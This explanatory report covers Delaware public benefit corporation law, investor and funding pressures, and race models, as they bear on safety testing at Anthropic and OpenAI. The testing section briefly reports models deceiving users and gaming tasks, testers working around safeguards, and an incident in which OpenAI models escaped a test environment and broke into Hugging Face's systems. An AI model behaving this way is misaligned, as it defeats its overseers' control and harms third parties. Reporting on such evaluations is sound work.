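# Public benefit corporation status and investor pressure on AI safety testing

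## What a public benefit corporation is and why AI developers use the form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit, and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Two of the leading AI developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the commercial arm of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), are PBCs. Both have raised very large sums from investors who expect a return. Both also test their models for dangerous abilities and behavior before release, which takes money and time. The legal form matters most when more testing would delay a product that investors are waiting for.

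### How a conventional company works

Shareholders own a company but do not manage it. They buy shares from the company or from another shareholder, and they gain when the shares rise in value or the company pays out profits. They elect a board of directors, which sets the company's strategy and makes its largest decisions. The board also hires and dismisses the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business day to day.

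The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document founders file with a state to create a company. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. A charter can give one class of shares the power to choose directors and another class a claim on most of the profits. Anthropic and OpenAI both use special shares to reserve the choice of at least some directors for holders other than ordinary investors.

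Directors and officers are fiduciaries, which the law firm MoFo defines as people who must act for another person's benefit in everything that falls within their relationship. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, an introduction to the law of the state where most large American companies incorporate, divides this duty into two parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide and to look critically at what management tells them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders and to keep their own interests out of their decisions.

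Directors of a conventional corporation must usually serve the shareholders' long-term financial interest. They may not break the law for profit, but they can spend on staff, charity or safety if they believe the spending will eventually pay off. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not overturn a decision that a board made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The board of a conventional AI company could therefore delay a launch to run more tests if it believed a disaster would cost shareholders more than the delay.

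The rule constrains directors more when they cannot connect the public good to shareholders' returns. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay, 2026), gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley. Gadinis says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to control a public forum when he offered to buy the company in 2022, rejecting the offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's board might have had to consider more than the price.

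### What the PBC form changes

Delaware enacted its PBC law in 2013, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an article from a firm that sets up companies for clients. Other states have similar laws, but Anthropic and OpenAI both use Delaware's.

A PBC remains a for-profit corporation in most respects. It has shareholders, can pay them dividends and can list its shares on a stock exchange. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, its charter must state in the heading that the company is a PBC and must name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. An artistic, religious or technological purpose would qualify. Directors must balance the named benefit, shareholders'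 financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A PBC's directors have a legal duty to consider the public benefit named in its charter. By contrast, Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, Ortutay notes, but the words had no legal force. PBC directors must balance the public benefit against other interests, which is a weaker duty than putting it first, and the statute contains no formula for how much each interest should count.

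People often confuse PBCs with nonprofits, partly because California law also uses "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders and cannot distribute its profits to owners. Its directors owe their duties to the mission and the public it serves, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out for OpenAI's nonprofit. In Delaware, the state attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The PBC statute provides no such representative for the public a PBC means to benefit, and it lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests with the public's.

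Nonprofits also disclose more than PBCs. OpenAI's nonprofit filed mission statements with the US tax authority each year, and the programmer Simon Willison looked for an Anthropic counterpart. He found that Anthropic, as a PBC, had no equivalent duty to file (Willison, 2026). He did find copies of its charter, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware.

PBCs are also often confused with "B Corps", which are companies certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit. Companies apply for the certificate and must meet B Lab's standards on matters such as the treatment of workers and the environment. Gaining or losing it does not change a company's legal form, whereas PBC status comes from the charter and state law. Delaware allows a PBC's charter or bylaws to require certification by an outside body but does not mandate it, so a company can be a PBC without any outsider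 checking how well it promotes its stated benefit.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's charter has named a public benefit since at least 2021. The earliest version that Willison describes committed the company to developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed that ending, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of its directors, within limits.

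Anthropic's founders wanted a structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors earn profits, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They reasoned that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. By that reasoning, investors' money is a means to the mission, and falling behind competitors threatens the mission, which is one reason commercial pressure can be hard to separate from the public purpose inside such a company.

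Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had said some investors might value the shares lower because of the company's PBC status. Shareholders generally do not favor the form, Ortutay reports, because it shifts power from them to the board. Any such discount did not prevent a record sale, possibly because enthusiasm for AI shares outweighed it.

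OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the PBC's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the change lets the company raise capital and attract and keep staff. A law review article, *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025), says OpenAI had found it impossible to combine profit-seeking and charity as a tax-exempt organization. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

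OpenAI's PBC charter adopts the nonprofit's mission as its public benefit, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) confirms. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by critics of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee. OpenAI's short version of the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The term roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Older statements of purpose were more explicit about money. The 2020 text that Fortune (2026) reproduces described a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

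Neither purpose mentions testing, and both are broad enough to support opposite decisions. A director who thinks a new model will speed up medical research could argue in good faith that releasing it early would benefit humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and might not ask how to measure that good.

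### What safety testing involves

Developers do safety testing before and around a model's release to find dangerous abilities or behavior and to check that the model's safeguards hold. Part of this testing measures whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out AI research on its own. Developers publish policies, called safety frameworks, that set out which results call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

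Testers also attack the safeguards by trying to talk a model into giving help it should refuse, or by looking for ways around the filters and monitoring that surround it. They also test whether the model, when nobody is trying to misuse it, deceives its users or finds ways to score well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Developers usually summarize the results in a document called a system card, published with the model.

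Some of this work goes to outsiders, who have less reason to overlook a bad result. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that this misses a lot, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and because much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Apollo's main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, which began well before there was a finished product to test. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

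In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a trial of a more thorough arrangement with four outside organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the program too restrictive, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders the same access as employees.

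Testing also uses computing power. Every test requires running the model, sometimes many thousands of times, on chips that could otherwise train its successor or serve paying customers. Testing can also use up days before a launch, particularly when a result is unclear and someone asks for another round. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony on this from Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee with authority over safety. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model. On many other occasions, it had only asked for information or more data before its final review, and those requests had also caused delays.

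### When testing costs investors money

Suppose a model is nearly ready, but tests have left doubt about its safeguards and the staff responsible want another month. During that month, the company keeps paying for people and chips, earns nothing from the new model, and may lose customers to a competitor that launches first.

The directors of a conventional corporation can agree to delay a launch for more testing if they believe the delay serves shareholders in the long run. A PBC's directors can also agree when they expect shareholders to end up poorer, because the public benefit counts in its own right. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as "legal latitude" for the company's board, which permits the board to wait but doesn't require it to. Kreps expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". When another month of testing would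 cost investors money, whether the legal form changes what the company does depends partly on who chooses the directors and who can challenge them, and partly on whether the decision reaches the board at all.

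## How investors' money bears on the time given to testing

A company that holds back a model for more tests loses sales. Computing contracts, funding conditions, shareholdings and, for a listed company, the duty to publish quarterly results can also make it harder to wait. But investors also lose money when a model causes harm, which gives them a reason to want thorough testing. That reason is stronger the more of the harm the company itself would have to pay for.

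### The cost of a month's delay

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to how much they use its models. A better model attracts more use, but PitchBook's investment note *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, at six to 12 months. A month's delay uses up a noticeable part of that time. PitchBook's analysts also think customers are slower to leave once they have built a model into their work, so a late launch need not lose many of them.

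Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. That is roughly $185 million a day. Delaying a new model by 30 days would therefore cost roughly $550 million, if the model would add 10% to revenue and the company never recovers the sales it misses during the delay.

The extra month of testing lowers the probability of a disaster. The table shows how large that reduction must be to offset the cost of the delay, first counting only the company's losses from a disaster and then counting all the harm. Both disaster figures are assumptions.

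| | Company's own loss | Whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $550 million | $550 million |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Reduction in probability needed to break even | 1.1 percentage points | 0.11 percentage points |

If the extra month cut the probability of disaster from 2% to 1.5%, the delay would save shareholders an expected $250 million, less than half of what it would cost them. It would save society as a whole an expected $2.5 billion. On these numbers, a board would wait if it counted everyone's losses but launch if it counted only shareholders' returns.

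The estimate of $550 million could be too high, because some customers would just buy a month later, or too low, because others would switch to a competitor and stay there. The calculation also treats lost revenue as lost profit, although a company that serves fewer customers needs fewer chips. Anthropic would save little this way in the short run, because it has already committed to pay for much of its computing.

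The $450 billion difference between the two disaster figures is harm to other people that the company never pays for. Victims can recover money only if they can show who caused their loss, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Shareholders also have limited liability, so they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover.

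### Contracts, milestones and shares

Anthropic has signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year.

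Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little customers use its models, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It has been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

Anthropic could still afford a single month's delay under these commitments. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, which would cover more than a year and a half of payments at the current rate. The $550 million in the example is less than half a percent of that $117 billion. The contracts would matter far more in a decision to slow down for a year, or to delay one model after another, because the later payments are sized for a much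 larger business.

Some of the money that investors have promised arrives only if the company meets targets. When Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026, it promised another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon had just announced $5 billion and a further $20 billion on similar terms (Gulf Today, 2026). The contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus allow Google to tie its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets.

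When funding depends on a revenue target, a short launch delay can cost a company much more than the lost sales, because the company may get billions of dollars late or not at all if it just misses the target. Other funding conditions don't depend on releases. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Anthropic shares as AMD's chips were delivered and put to use, and more testing would not slow that down. Going public also reduced Anthropic's dependence on Google's conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering, which cut the conditional funding still available from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner.

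OpenAI has a comparable arrangement with Amazon, though the public knows less about it. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion first and $35 billion later. GeekWire found in the filings that either an OpenAI share listing or an undisclosed milestone can oblige Amazon to pay the remaining $35 billion. Outsiders cannot tell whether that milestone depends on revenue, a new model or something else.

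Amazon also supplies OpenAI with computing power, and such overlaps are common. Seven companies bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and five of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.4%. Cloud companies' online marketplaces, which help sell Anthropic's models, brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company in this position profits from Anthropic's growth as a supplier, a reseller and an owner.

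According to Anthropic's prospectus, these partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they cannot vote out directors who delay a model. Their contracts give them other leverage. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its chips. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that one has. Investors can still have influence without votes, as when they helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI after its board dismissed him in 2023.

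Anthropic's 5,300 employees also hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, though the shares are probably not evenly divided. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the price afterward. The people who run the tests and argue over the results therefore stand to lose money if a delay disappoints the market. A disaster would also cost them money, but that loss is less certain than the cost of a delay.

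A listed company must also publish its results every quarter. The delay in the example would remove only about 3% of a quarter's revenue, but investors in a fast-growing company watch the growth rate. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Losing $550 million would have lowered third-quarter growth to about 42%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI, reports that prediction markets lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue, even before the shares were trading. A launch that slips from the last weeks of one quarter into the next can therefore look worse to investors than it is.

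Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to pressure the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety: "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." He argued that the money raised makes this promise easier to keep, and it does help Anthropic afford delays. But the money also came from new shareholders who expect a return, and Anthropic has not been public long enough to show which effect is stronger.

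### Why rivals cut safety even when they fear disaster

How much a company loses by waiting depends partly on what competitors do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

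Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A company's *e* would be high if its investors expected whoever launched first to take most of the market.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team expects to gain *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams keep trimming as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop when the two are equal:

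*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With five teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 in equilibrium and the probability of disaster is 60%, even though every team would much rather see a rival succeed than see a disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.24, compared with 0.6 if all five chose complete safety. But if one team reduced its safety slightly while the others kept to complete safety, it would gain two and a half times as much as it lost from the extra risk, so the teams would not all keep to complete safety. With only two teams and the same values, both choose complete safety.

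In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. When teams can see each other's capabilities, the strongest team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. It sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, so a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% when teams know no one's capability, including their own, to 67% when they know everyone's.

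The model assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and keep many of their customers between releases. It also assumes that every team bears the full harm of a disaster. Shareholders bear only part of it, so the model may understate how much a company would be willing to risk.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers finish it in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. These figures depend on assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and are not a forecast. Gan also finds that one developer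 slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A board with the legal freedom to wait can make its own AI safer, but it may do little to slow the industry.

Although knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous, rivals might wait together if each could quickly see that the others had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. When the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until the disaster happens.

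*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can cause companies to deploy AI too early, but that companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race toward human-level AI once the market is large enough, even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

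A little experimental evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a study in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it built up a risk to the participant of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind could all lead people to choose unsafe development, and that their attitude to risk alone did not explain it. A game between volunteers is very different from a board meeting, where lawyers, colleagues and a written safety policy also influence the decision.

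### Why investors might want more testing

Investors have money at stake in safety as well as in speed. After a serious failure, business customers who can cancel at short notice could leave, and Anthropic's revenue would then fall much faster than its computing bills. But customers vary in how much they care about safety. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2026) argue that a company's business model can lead its users to demand more or less safety and security.

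Safety restrictions can also drive customers away. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. An investor who looked only at sales might draw different lessons from this dispute than from a failed safeguard.

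Governments can also stop a product from earning money. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar government order would cost it billions in revenue. Better testing benefits shareholders if it makes such an order less likely, but it cannot protect a company from an order issued for reasons other than safety.

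Lawsuits are another risk, and some could come from shareholders. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement that mattered to investors, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For false statements outside the prospectus, shareholders usually have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, can also bring cases.

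Securities law gives a listed AI developer a reason to be accurate about safety. Claiming that a model had passed a test that nobody ran would be risky. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would be much harder to attack, because courts often consider such language too vague to mislead anyone. Securities law also does not require any particular amount of testing, so a company that told investors it tested its models for only a week, and did so, would not have deceived them.

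A company can also get into trouble for playing down a danger that its own staff believe is greater. The State of AI, a commentary site, raised this possibility before Anthropic's listing because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, had publicly described risks far worse than a financial loss. The site also pointed out that disclosure rules assume the worst outcome for investors is losing their money. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus plays down the danger considerably.

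### Disclosures about delayed and withheld models

Anthropic tells investors that it may delay a release, restrict access to a model or keep it from general use, depending on what its assessments find. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes this part of the prospectus and asks whether the company could do so if it meant missing a revenue target. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes that before any launch the finance chief should estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and staff pay. On the assumptions used above, such a delay would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in revenue.

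The prospectus also describes a delay that has already happened. Anthropic put off the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company has therefore accepted a delay about as long as the one in the worked example. But this decision concerned security before training, when no finished product was waiting to go on sale, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do after a worrying test result just before a launch.

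Anthropic also warns that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' duties as a PBC may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. These warnings will make it harder for shareholders who lose money because of a delay to argue that the company misled them about that risk.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much it would be willing to give up for safety. On this reading, the company supports slower development only if the whole industry slows down, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. That position would still allow Anthropic to delay a particular model while trying to keep up with its rivals.

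OpenAI has not published a document of this kind for investors. It filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, NPR reports.

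## The directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance three interests. The law does not rank them, and it protects almost any balance that a careful and impartial board chooses. A PBC's board can therefore delay a model for more safety testing at shareholders' expense, or launch it immediately. A conventional board can also pay for testing if it expects shareholders to gain in the long run, so the PBC form matters most when directors do not expect that gain, and when they sell the company.

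### What the statute requires

Under section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law, a PBC is meant to produce a public benefit and "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". The section does not define "responsible" or "sustainable".

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires directors to balance three interests. The first is shareholders' financial interest, which does not include a shareholder's personal wish for safer AI. The second is the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. For an AI developer, these people could include users, employees and anyone a misused model might injure, and directors must consider their interests even if the charter does not mention safety. The third is the public benefit named in the charter, which at Anthropic and OpenAI is so broad that it overlaps almost entirely with the second interest.

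Directors must balance all three interests, so they may not ignore any of them. But the statute sets no weights, minimum amounts or order of priority. One board could give up $1 billion in revenue for a small reduction in risk, another could accept the same risk to earn the $1 billion, and both could say they had balanced the interests.

Section 365(b) limits the duty in two ways. First, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by an AI model therefore cannot sue the directors for balancing badly. Second, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders if they are disinterested, inform themselves before deciding, and do not strike a balance that everyone of "ordinary, sound judgment" would reject.

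The legal bar for the directors' balancing decision is low, since the decision passes if even one sensible person could approve it. The directors must also be disinterested, meaning they have no personal stake that conflicts with their duty. Owning shares in the company does not usually count as such a stake.

### What a conventional board can spend on safety

A dispute over the classified-advertising site craigslist shows the limits of a conventional board's freedom. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, which let people post most advertisements for free. The online marketplace eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had started a competing site. In 2008, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it very costly for anyone to build up a large block of shares. The plan effectively stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to a single buyer. Newmark and Buckmaster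 said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court canceled the plan. The judge admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities but held that they could not run a for-profit corporation for purely philanthropic ends while another shareholder wanted a return. He wrote that concern for other people "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and the two men had made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture would produce that value. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing.

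Conventional boards can still give some services away and accept some avoidable costs after this case. Courts examine poison pills more closely than ordinary spending because directors can use them to protect their own positions. The same judge explained that the business judgment rule applies to ordinary decisions, so a court will not question a rational belief that higher wages, a gift to charity or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Craigslist's free advertisements could be good business, since they attracted the large audience that employers and New York property brokers paid to reach.

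A conventional AI developer can defend its testing budget in the same way, by pointing to the losses a serious failure would cause. Its directors don't have to show that testing will pay for itself within a year. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) writes that directors should aim to increase a company's value over the long term, because shareholders' capital is presumptively permanent and a corporation has no fixed end date.

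The case Laster decided concerned harm a company causes to everyone else. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argued that the company increased its profits at the expense of the wider economy. Most of Meta's shareholders also owned shares in many other companies, so McRitchie claimed that this harm left them worse off overall. To illustrate Meta's priorities, the complaint compared the $5 billion that the board said the company had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on share buybacks in 2021.

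Laster dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of a wider portfolio or as members of the public. Economists use the term externality for harm that a company causes but does not pay for, such as factory pollution. Laster thought governments should deal with externalities through regulation, because state company law is "a poor vehicle for addressing" them.

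In the 30-day delay example, $450 billion of the harm from a disaster is an externality, and a conventional board has no duty to shareholders to prevent it. Lawyers disagree about whether such a board may choose to prevent it anyway. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that Laster's language was too strict, and that the business judgment rule lets directors avoid harming others even though no court can make them. The judge in *eBay v. Newmark*, however, required some eventual value for shareholders.

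This disagreement rarely affects a testing decision, because directors can almost always give a business reason. Nobody knows precisely how likely an AI disaster is, or how many customers one would drive away, so a board can believe in good faith that another month of tests is worth the money. A conventional board gets into legal difficulty only if it admits that it wants to delay even though it expects shareholders to lose in the long run, which a PBC's board can say openly.

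### Selling the company

Once a conventional board has decided to sell the company for cash, it can make much less use of long-term business reasons for careful testing. The shareholders will no longer own the company, so they will not gain from the loyal customers or good reputation that testing might bring later.

The Delaware Supreme Court established this rule in 1986 in a case about the cosmetics company Revlon. As Laster recounts, Revlon's board had persuaded shareholders to exchange some of their shares for notes, a form of debt. Pantry Pride and the private equity firm Forstmann Little then competed to buy the company. The board accepted Forstmann's offer of $57.25 a share, partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes. The agreement also made it harder for Pantry Pride to offer more.

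The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by protecting the noteholders. While a company remains independent, its board may help lenders, employees or customers if this also benefits shareholders. Once the board decides to sell, the directors become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". This duty, known as the *Revlon* duty, applies when control of a company changes hands, including in some deals where nobody buys the whole company.

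Suppose two companies want to buy an AI developer. One offers $100 billion and plans to dismiss most of the testing staff, while the other offers $95 billion and promises to keep them. If the developer is a conventional corporation and both offers are in cash and equally certain to go through, its board must choose the higher one. A PBC's board might be able to choose the lower offer because of its effect on safety, but shareholders usually vote on a merger and could still reject it.

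### The first ruling on PBC directors

A Delaware court first gave direct guidance on what the PBC statute requires of directors when the statute was 13 years old, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Nathan Cook, a judge of the Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears Delaware's company disputes, issued the ruling on 29 July 2026.

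*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Cook describes MPower as growing but short of cash. The company's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by 31 January 2025, and its attempt to sell new shares had failed.

Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of MPower's common shares and had lent it nearly $109 million. On 30 January, one day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing if they could convert their existing loans into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 when MPower last raised money in 2021. Conversion would increase the two firms' stake to nearly 85% and reduce everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%, so another shareholder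 with 10% would be left with about 2%.

Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors, who did not vote on the proposal. The board gave the final decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, and gave other possible investors nine days to make an offer. Shareholders who owned more than half the company objected and asked for a vote, which MPower's lawyer and chief executive had also recommended. The committee approved the deal in March without a shareholder vote. The two firms also gained the right to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board.

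Some other shareholders sued the committee's members, arguing that they should have searched harder for a better deal. In a conventional corporation, this would have been a *Revlon* case. Cook first distinguished what directors must do from how strictly a court reviews whether they did it. PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because that duty would contradict section 365(a), which requires them to consider other interests too.

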